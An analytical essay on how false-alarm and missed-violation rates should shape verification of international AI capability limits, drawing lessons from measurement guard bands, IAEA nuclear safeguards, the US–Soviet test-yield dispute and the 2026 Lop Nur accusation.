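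The guide illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. A police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, the speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be at least 99.9 percent sure before they write a ticket, so the cut-off is about 107 km/h. On the 100-task test, similar caution requires a score of 66, which misses 87 percent of models whose true success rate is 60 percent. Society can tolerate a driver who escapes a ticket at 104 km/h, but whether it can tolerate a missed model depends on how the treaty's drafters weigh the harm of a missed violation against the harm of a false accusation, a ratio they express in the width of the guard band.

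A guard band also determines who bears the burden of proof. The accuser must prove a violation under the rule of 59, whereas guarded acceptance would require the state to prove compliance, which on 100 tasks means a score of 41 or less. A treaty could use both rules, counting 59 or more as over the limit, 41 or less as under it, and anything between as inconclusive. But a compliant model at 45 percent would get an inconclusive result about three times in four, and its government would not be cleared when it deserved to be. With 400 tasks, the inconclusive zone narrows from about 17 points to about 8.

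Under the guide's guarded rejection, a less precise test needs a wider band, so the accused benefits from poor measurement. An accused state that controls access to its model could exploit this by allowing only a short test. OIML describes a remedy for checks on measuring instruments, which is to cap the uncertainty. Inspectors may use the simple cut-off only if twice the standard uncertainty is no more than a third of the largest permitted error. A treaty could likewise refuse to recognise any test with a standard deviation above, say, 2.5 points, which would oblige the accused state to allow the equivalent of 400 independent tasks. The guide also assumes that testers have already corrected for known systematic errors, and a band sized for random error gives little protection against bias.

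### A year of tests

An agency would test many models, so even a low error rate would produce several false alarms. If it runs 160 tests a year on compliant models, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 8 a year. The chance of a year with none is about 1 in 3,700.

Eight false alarms is the worst case, because the 5 percent rate applies to models exactly at the limit. If all 160 models had a true rate of 45 percent, the rule of 59 would produce a false alarm only about once every two years. But the worst case is plausible, because if capability is valuable, a developer who obeys the treaty has a strong incentive to build right up to the limit.

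A stricter rule for each test would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole year below 5 percent, each of the 160 tests may have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.03 percent. The agency would then have to require a score of 68 out of 100 before raising an alarm, and it would miss a 60 percent model 94 percent of the time.

Two-stage testing works much better. The OIML guide describes how laboratories screen farm animals for nandrolone, a banned growth steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. The legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory with a standard deviation of 0.20 treats a result of 2.37 or more as suspect. The laboratory then runs a confirmation test on the suspect sample before there are any consequences.

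For the AI agency, the first stage could be 100 tasks with the loose rule of 51, which misses only 3 percent of models at 60 percent. Every model that fails then takes 1,000 fresh independent tasks, and the agency declares a violation if it passes 550 or more. If all 160 compliant models sat at the limit, about 74 would need the expensive second test, but the agency would wrongly accuse one only about once in 16 years. It would still catch a 60 percent model 97 percent of the time. The second test must use fresh tasks, because reusing the first 100 would count a model's lucky passes again.

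The same problem can arise inside a single test. Elicitation usually means trying several setups, and testers may be tempted to report the best score. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good setups on a model at the limit, with new tasks for each. The chance that at least one scores 59 or more is about 36 percent, compared with 4 percent for a setup chosen in advance. The tester should choose the best setup on one group of tasks and then score it on another.

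### What an alarm means when cheating is rare

Suppose 2 percent of parties are cheating, and a test catches 90 percent of cheats but raises a false alarm for 5 percent of compliant parties. Out of 1,000 tests, 20 involve a cheat, and 18 of those raise an alarm. The other 980 involve a compliant party, and 49 of those raise an alarm. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, are true.

Many people expect an answer near 90 or 95 percent. But 90 percent is the chance of an alarm given cheating, and the diplomat with an alarm on her desk needs the chance of cheating given an alarm. The two are linked by

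$$\text{odds of cheating after the alarm}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{detection probability}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

The odds of a violation before the alarm are 2 to 98. The detection probability divided by the false-alarm rate is $0.90/0.05=18$, so the alarm multiplies those odds by 18. That is strong evidence, but a violation was so unlikely beforehand that its probability is still only about 27 percent. For the treaty body to be 80 percent sure after one alarm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 percent if the detection probability stayed the same.

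Governments will also disagree about the starting probability. An accuser who thinks that 20 percent of parties in the suspect's position cheat will conclude from an alarm that the probability of cheating is 82 percent. The suspect's allies, starting from 2 percent, will conclude from the same alarm that it is 27 percent. Both calculations are correct. The testing body can stay out of the dispute by publishing its two error rates and no final probability.

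A second, independent alarm would raise the 27 percent to about 87 percent. But if the first alarm came from something that stays the same between tests, such as an answer key that leaked into the model's training data, the second test will probably repeat the mistake and add no evidence.

The OIML guide also notes that errors depend on how close the products are to the tolerance limit. A factory whose products rarely fall near the limit makes few wrong decisions even with a mediocre gauge. Similarly, a treaty can rely on a modest test if its parties mostly stay far below the limit, but it needs a better one if they operate close to it.

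### How nuclear inspectors set the numbers

The IAEA has had to put figures on these choices for about half a century, starting with the size of violation that matters. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

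At plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powders or liquids, inspectors take the amount present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the amount they find at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant starts with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 310 kg. It should have 30 kg left. If the measured stock is 26 kg, then 4 kg is unaccounted for.

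Whether a missing 4 kg sets off an alarm depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the whole balance. The inspectors start by assuming that nothing is missing and choose a false-alarm probability before they run the test. The glossary gives 1 percent as a typical value, which puts the alarm threshold at 2.33 standard deviations. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives the usual range as 2 to 3. With a $\sigma$ of 1.5 kg, the threshold is 3.5 kg and the missing 4 kg sets off the alarm, but with a $\sigma$ of 2.2 kg, the threshold is 5.1 kg and it doesn't.

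The detection probability follows from the same quantities. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, derive it for a diversion of size $M$:

$$\text{detection probability}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma}-z\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations and $z$ is the alarm threshold in standard deviations, here 2.33. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 8 kg has gone, the plant needs a $\sigma$ of about 2.2 kg or less.

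A dishonest operator can also falsify the records so that the balance comes out right. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of containers and compare them with the declared contents. The glossary lists three common levels of detection probability for planning such samples: 20, 50 and 90 percent. If a store holds $N$ containers, a thief must tamper with at least $D$ of them, and the inspectors will tolerate a probability $\beta$ of missing him, the sample they need is

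$$n=N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right).$$

If a store held 500 cylinders of low-enriched uranium, each with 60 kg of uranium-235, a thief would have to tamper with at least two to get the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity. Inspectors would need to check 53 cylinders for a 20 percent chance of catching him, 147 for 50 percent, and 342 for 90 percent. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a tampered cylinder when they measure it. According to the glossary, the detection probability they achieve may be lower than the level they chose.

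Inspectors also assume that the cheat knows all this and will choose the diversion that is hardest to detect. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, search for that diversion and report the probability of detecting it. In their example, which uses invented but realistic data for an enrichment plant, a thief's best plan is to take nearly all the uranium-235 in one enriched cylinder and the rest from depleted stock. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so the chance that they pick the emptied one is under 9 percent. Their chance of noticing anything at all is 11.2 percent.

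Under a capability limit, a government that intends to cheat and knows the decision rule will build a model that succeeds on 55 percent of tasks rather than 60 percent if the weaker model meets its needs. The 100-task test, which flags a violation at 59 or more successes, catches a 55 percent model only about 24 percent of the time.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic describe a "second action level" after an alarm, at which inspectors find out whether the discrepancy has an innocent cause. They stress that exceeding the threshold is not by itself a statement that anyone diverted material. They also fix the total false-alarm probability before dividing it between the balance test and the test of the records, so that running two tests doesn't double the false alarms.

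#### Goals that inspectors often miss

The nuclear numbers look firmer than they are. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recalls that an advisory group of experts proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The agency accepted them on that basis, not as requirements. Limited resources and resistance from member countries then kept inspections less frequent than the guidelines implied.

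Cochran also criticizes the goals themselves. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, yet it aims to detect the diversion of such material within one month. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued that the significant quantities for weapon-usable material are about eight times too high. With their figure, the 90 percent test above would need a $\sigma$ of under 0.3 kg instead of 2.2 kg.

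His most damaging point is that, although the formula is sound, the instruments are not precise enough for a large plant. He puts the usual inventory difference at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, at 0.5 to 1 percent of what passes through it. A large commercial plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the difference is 40 to 80 kg, and a state could divert a significant quantity (8 kg) in about a month and hide it within that difference. If 40 kg were the standard deviation of a yearly balance, the test would have less than a 2 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

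That is a fair criticism of the claim that material balances alone can guard a large plant, but it does less damage to the practice of setting numbers in advance. Because the agency has published the quantity it wants to detect, Cochran can show that the test is too weak and dispute the quantity itself. An AI agency that promised only "effective verification" would be much harder to criticise.

### Error rates in proposals for AI agreements

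Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have focused most on missed violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks, and calls for mechanisms that make it difficult to lie without getting caught. Harack and colleagues also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Under their definition of success, no monitored facility violates the agreement and inspectors find every existing stock of chips above the threshold. None of these goals includes a maximum acceptable false-alarm rate.

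That is understandable for a young field in which the first worry is whether anyone can catch a determined cheat. But false alarms already affect the conclusions. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden data centres will fail before other parts of the system, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. Suppose analysts screen 100,000 buildings, five of which hide banned chips, and wrongly flag 1 percent of the innocent ones. They will have about 1,000 false alarms and at most five true ones. An easy way to rule out the false alarms may help more than a better satellite camera.

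*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor data traffic, and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues value this redundancy because a cheat would have to defeat every layer, but it can also increase false alarms. Suppose each layer independently catches 60 percent of violations and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If an alarm from any one layer is enough, the system catches over 99 percent of violations but falsely flags 26 percent of compliant states. If at least two layers must raise an alarm, it still catches 96 percent of violations, and false alarms fall to about 3 percent. Baker and colleagues recognise that states will have to decide how to act on ambiguous findings, and states could start by agreeing how many layers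 must raise an alarm.

*When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, comes closest to the nuclear approach. In its model agreement, the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. For a capability limit, they could choose how large an excess counts as significant, as the IAEA did when it chose 8 kg of plutonium.

Suppose negotiators wanted to detect scores 10 percentage points over a limit of 50 percent, and borrowed the nuclear figures of 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms. The agency would need about 320 independent tasks, or about 700 if they came in families of 5 with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. That would be a lot of work but quite possible. If 2 percent of parties were cheating, an alarm would be correct about 65 percent of the time. The agency could then say that a violation was more likely than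 not, but it could not claim clear and convincing evidence. It would have good reason to run a second test before any government made an accusation.

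## When the instrument is biased: accusations over nuclear tests

The error rates in the last section hold only if a test's scores scatter around the true value. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a limit on nuclear tests, largely because its method of measuring Soviet explosions overestimated their size.

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments pledged to observe the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

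The main critical history of the dispute comes from opponents of nuclear testing. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that officials misused technical doubts to hold off a complete test ban. Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted such a ban. Gregory van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Both rest on physics that other people, including some at American weapons laboratories, could check.

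### From ground motion to kilotons

American seismologists had no stations inside the Soviet Union in the 1970s, so they worked from waves that reached instruments thousands of kilometres away. They relied mainly on P waves, the fast compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. Each station's recording gives a magnitude,

$$m_b=\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{A}{T}\right)+C,$$

where $A$ is the size of the ground's movement in nanometres, $T$ is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and $C$ corrects for distance. Seismologists average the magnitudes from many stations. A difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in ground motion.

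They then convert the average magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The government kept its own constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

$$\log_{10}(\text{yield in kilotons})=1.25\,m_b-4.95.$$

A magnitude of 5.7 gives 150 kilotons, so a Nevada test above 5.7 would appear to break the limit.

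The Nevada formula doesn't work for Soviet tests because the rock there is different. Nevada lies in a geologically young region, and the hot, possibly half-molten rock deep beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a much stronger signal there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

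Analysts correct for the bias by subtracting an estimate of it from the magnitude before using the formula. Small differences in this correction produce large differences in the calculated yield. The largest Soviet tests of the early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2.

| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
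| 0.45 | 175 kilotons |

### Half a correction

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors nuclear tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration later protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet readings needed a correction. But it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government adopted a correction of 0.2 magnitude units when the evidence for Semipalatinsk already pointed to at least 0.4.

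Suppose the right correction was 0.45, their preferred figure. A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.15. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 5.95, which the formula converts to roughly 310 kilotons. On average, a test at the treaty's limit would therefore appear to be about twice the limit.

The readings also had random error. US officials described their method as accurate to a "factor of two", which means that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. Without any bias, a test at the limit would give a reading above it half the time. With the half-sized correction, it would do so about 98 percent of the time, and even a 75-kiloton test would do so about half the time.

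More data would not have corrected the bias, because every P wave from Semipalatinsk starts out through the same cold rock. Averaging over many stations only reduces the scatter that comes from local geology near each instrument.

A second method with different weaknesses exposed the bias. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. The uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times higher than the surface-wave estimates. A correction of 0.45 made the two agree for Semipalatinsk, and 0.35 did the same for the other Soviet site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. A separate calculation from the travel times of P waves also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

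The 1977 panel's caution was reasonable if a missed violation is much worse than a false accusation. But the panel built that caution into the measurement, where a reader of the final figure could not see it. A diplomat who read "300 kilotons" would take it for the best estimate, when it was closer to a worst case. If the panel had published its best estimate and left the margin to the decision rule, as a guard band does, everyone could have seen how much of the accusation came from seismology and how much from caution.

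### Treating doubt as evidence

The government's account of its random error was also misleading. In early 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American side in talks on test limits, told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a real yield as high as 300. A listener could easily conclude that tests at twice the limit would normally appear to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or lower. It put the chance of two such tests both appearing to comply at about 1 in 1,600, and of three at 1 in 64,000.

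The last two figures are too optimistic because they treat the errors on different tests as independent. According to the same study, most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the test site, and analysts had inflated the random error to account for it. A country that knew of a systematic error making all its tests look small could exploit it to cheat. But surface-wave evidence suggested that the uncorrected part of the error made Soviet tests look large, which would not have helped Moscow hide a violation.

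William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, made a different mistake in June 1988. He told Congress that the United States aimed to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, but could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he concluded.

This puts the burden of proof on the accused, and it is also bad statistics. Suppose a test is measured at 180 kilotons and its real yield was either 150 or 200. If the method is accurate to within a factor of two, that reading multiplies the odds of the larger yield by only about 1.1. If it is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the reading multiplies them by about 1.9. A reading from a poor instrument therefore leaves people believing roughly what they believed before. Burns could truthfully have said "we cannot verify compliance", but evidence this weak could not justify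 calling a violation "likely".

A better approach was to examine the whole record and compare it with American tests. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Some high estimates are bound to occur when a country tests up to the limit. If it sets off 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a 92 percent chance that a factor-of-two method will estimate at least one of them at 225 kilotons or more.

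Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. This finding carries some weight because a weapons laboratory had little reason to make a test ban look easy to verify.

#### One or two slight breaches a year

Designers can't predict exactly how much energy a new device will release, so the treaty's negotiators expected some accidental overshooting. The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such a breach would still be cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it. People involved in the debate called this allowance the "whoops" clause.

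The clause covered errors by the country that set off the bomb but not by the country that measured it, and it gave no figure for "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a calculated yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation had probably occurred, but the clause contained no such rule. A country could also deliberately run one test a year slightly over the limit and call it an accident. The study advised choosing a limit at which small excesses don't matter much.

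### The accusers' best arguments

The accusers had an argument that the error in the correction could not explain. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concentrated on changes at a single site, Semipalatinsk. The rock there affects the P waves from every test in the same way, so two tests can be compared reliably even if nobody knows the true yield of either. Soon after Washington adopted its correction in 1977, the yields of the largest tests at the site appeared to double. If the later tests were within the 150-kiloton limit, the earlier ones must have been under 75 kilotons, and the Heritage Foundation found it incredible that the Soviet Union had tested at less than half the permitted yield for almost three years.

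The published magnitudes make the puzzle harder, if anything. The maximum rose from about 5.8 just after the treaty took effect to about 6.2. Using the formula above with a correction of 0.45, this corresponds to an increase in yield from about 55 to 175 kilotons.

But the argument assumes that Soviet designers would always use the full allowance. The Office of Technology Assessment records other explanations. A similar pattern of testing had appeared at the site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. The study also points out that by 1987 Moscow had offered to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakh site, which would make estimates of past as well as future tests more accurate. If the Soviet Union had been cheating there for years, calibration would have helped the United States prove it.

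Some doubt about Soviet compliance remained. Even with their large correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the five biggest explosions at an average of about 175 kilotons, with individual estimates from 155 to 195. They gave the average a standard deviation of 5 to 10 kilotons, so random error alone could hardly explain the excess over the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. They expected some further seismological detail to explain it, which was reasonable but only a guess. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and his colleagues used a different calculation and put the six largest tests at an average of about 150 kilotons. The two teams' averages for the largest tests therefore differed by about 25 kilotons, although both teams doubted the charge.

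The Heritage Foundation counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared substantially over the 150-kiloton limit, and it listed Soviet motives for exceeding it, above all new warheads for destroying American missile silos. If Moscow was testing at 300 kilotons, a missed violation could have affected the nuclear balance. The Nixon and Ford administrations, by contrast, had thought that American monitors would notice a sustained programme above the limit, and that an occasional undetected test would bring little military advantage. Evernden and Marsh thought that the Soviet Union would gain nothing technically from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

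The accusers' evidence justified an investigation, and "raises concerns" would have described it fairly. But the correction was half the size it should have been, which made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

### An American test reads over the limit

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable. Analysts calculate the shock's speed from how fast the cable shortens, then use that speed to estimate the yield. The administration predicted an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock.

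CORRTEX also infers yield from the movement of rock, although officials described it as a direct measurement. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which stretch of data the analyst uses. For an American test called Piledriver, which had a known yield of 62 kilotons, the average estimate was 110 kilotons with one stretch of CORRTEX data and 60 with a slightly shorter one. Analysts know which stretch to use from earlier tests in the same kind of rock.

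In 1988 the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each side visited the other's test site. Soviet scientists watched in Nevada as two CORRTEX cables measured an American explosion. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, the readings were about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The State Department announced that the test conformed to the treaty, and the American ambassador to the talks said that its yield was clearly below the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons from a distance, using the method that Washington had dismissed.

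The American officials were probably right about their own test, even though it made the United States a likely violator by the standard Burns had set out that June. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a real yield as low as 125, and CORRTEX had performed as its supporters promised. But the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests with slightly high readings.

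### Calibration, and twelve years without it

A biased instrument can be corrected by calibration, which means measuring things whose true value is known and adjusting the instrument to match. At a test site, this requires a few explosions of known yield, so that scientists can measure their seismic signals and work out the correction for the ground there.

The treaty's negotiators knew this, so its protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two explosions from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate held back partly because it doubted that Soviet yields could be verified, and without ratification the two sides did not exchange the data that would have reduced those doubts. They finally did so in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

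The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union could lie about the yields it reported. If it reported a 300-kiloton explosion as 150 kilotons, every later test would look half its real size. This was a good objection, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts doubted the value of unchecked data. It proposed using CORRTEX on the calibration explosions, with American staff present, and relying on seismic stations for the other tests. CORRTEX required foreigners at the test site and could not detect a secret test elsewhere, but a few supervised measurements could correct the seismic network's yield estimates for years.

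Combining several methods helps with random error. If $Z$ independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of $K$, the combined factor is

$$F=K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}.$$

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. This calculation covers only random error, so any bias that remains in the methods limits the gain. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that combining methods and calibrating them would reduce the uncertainty of seismic yield estimates at the Soviet site to a factor of 1.3, as good as CORRTEX.

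In its first compliance report, in February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty in September. Van der Vink and Paine think the purpose of the dispute had always been delay. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government valued CORRTEX because arguing about it used up time that might have gone to a complete ban. That is good evidence about some officials, but the whole dispute need not have been in bad faith, because a cautious panel and an uncalibrated site were enough to produce the high readings.

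### A faint signal from Lop Nur

In a newer accusation, there is hardly any signal to argue about. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It is not yet in force because nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that this was the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban. Earlier reports had raised only "concerns". DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means muffling the explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity.

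Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 from the direction of Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, about 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's worldwide monitoring network, was much less sure. Its instruments had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at or above which the network can identify explosions. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said it was not possible to assess the cause with confidence from this data alone.

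Other specialists could not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a weak signal at the time of the alleged test. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one group of tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They added that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace.

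Small events are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive technique that looks for signals resembling those of known past events. He found 30 events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most fell within one nine-hour stretch of the day, which suggests open-pit mining and other industry, although analysts have yet to check these automatic detections. The network's official catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. One tremor of magnitude 2.75 is therefore weak evidence unless something distinguishes it from the many others.

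Decoupling makes the size of the alleged explosion almost impossible to determine. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies that Liang cites, a cavity in salt has reduced the apparent yield of a test by a factor of 70, while one in hard rock would reduce it by 20 to 40. A signal that looks like 5 tonnes might therefore come from a 5-tonne blast in solid ground, a muffled blast of 100 to 200 tonnes in rock, or one of 350 tonnes in salt. The Soviet dispute concerned only a factor of two. The geology of the Chinese site is also disputed. Liang writes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite or similar rock, whereas Rodgers and Bermudez think the site suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake.

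The two cases also differ in what the accuser had to prove. Everyone agreed that the Soviet explosions were nuclear tests, and the argument was about their size. In 2026 the argument is about whether there was a nuclear explosion, and its size is legally irrelevant because any nuclear explosion would violate the ban. Calibration at a known site could largely settle a dispute about size, but settling whether an explosion was nuclear or happened at all may need inspectors on the ground. The treaty's procedures for disputed claims become available only when it enters into force.

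Both governments had motives that bear on how far to trust their claims. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno referred to this announcement just before he made the accusation. The United States may have secret evidence that would settle the matter, but the published evidence supports little more than a finding of "raises concerns."

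On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as an imitation of the muffled kind of test that China allegedly carried out. The experiment is useful for calibration, but it came more than seven months after the accusation. It also took place in American ground, which might matter, as the Nevada formula shows.

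### Reference models for AI tests

An AI testing laboratory could easily repeat the Nevada mistake. Its staff develop their prompts, tools and software on the models they can get, which will often come from their own country. Another country's models may expect tools in a different format or work best in a different language, so methods that bring out the full capabilities of familiar models may bring out much less of theirs.

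Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 50 percent of tasks, and two models from rival countries can each solve 55 percent. A laboratory with long experience of the first country's models measures 54 percent for that country's model and 40 percent for the other. Here the bias protects the foreign model, whereas in the Soviet case it worked against the accused. If the laboratory corrects foreign scores by adding 15 points, it would find that the second model breaks the treaty, but if it adds 7, it would find that the model complies. Running another thousand tasks would not show which correction is right, and a government that already suspects its rival will prefer the larger one.

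Bias can also work against the accused. If a laboratory spends three months testing a rival's model and a week testing a domestic one, the rival's will look more capable even when the two are equal. The simplest protection is the kind of comparison that cast doubt on the Soviet charge. A laboratory that reports a foreign model as over the limit should run the same protocol, with the same effort, on models from its own country and publish both sets of scores.

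Calibration would need shared reference models that every laboratory could test and whose abilities all sides accept. Each country's developers would have to supply some, because calibration on one country's models might not hold for another's, just as more tests in Nevada could not have revealed how seismic waves travel under Kazakhstan. Finding out what a reference model can do is harder than finding the yield of a bomb. Chemists can determine a bomb's yield to within about 10 percent from its radioactive debris, without using seismic waves. AI testers have no equivalent method, since a better team might always get more out of a model. A developer could train a model to a known standard on particular tasks, but testers might learn little from it about models that acquired their skills in the ordinary way.

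The Heritage Foundation's worry about false yields applies here. A state could supply a reference model whose abilities are unusually easy to elicit. Testers who calibrated on it would underestimate how much they were missing in that state's other models. Joint teams could reduce the risk by choosing reference models at random from those already in commercial use and testing them, much as American staff could use their own cables to check a Soviet calibration explosion. They would have to repeat the work as new kinds of model appeared.

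Governments that want to limit AI capabilities could exchange reference models while they are still negotiating a treaty, when a surprising score would be a technical problem and would not yet lead to an accusation. Washington and Moscow instead made the exchange of calibration data depend on ratification, and then spent years arguing about whether the uncalibrated readings were good enough to justify ratifying the treaty.

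## Whether the score measures what the treaty forbids

Calibration can correct a test whose scores are too high or too low, but not one that measures the wrong thing. The seismologists knew what quantity they were estimating, because a bomb has a yield whether or not anyone measures it. A ban on models "able to break into a defended computer network without human help" is less definite, and two honest testers could disagree about a model simply because they interpret that phrase differently.

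### From a phrase to a test

Construct validity depends on the "measurement construct", the testers' term for what they are trying to measure. In July 2026, government testers completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before they test, list what they leave out, and measure its parts separately if it has several.

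The word "defended" in a treaty can be read in more than one way. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model that completes The Last Ones but not Zero Energy would violate the treaty on one reading of "defended" but not on another. More runs would not settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the drafters meant.

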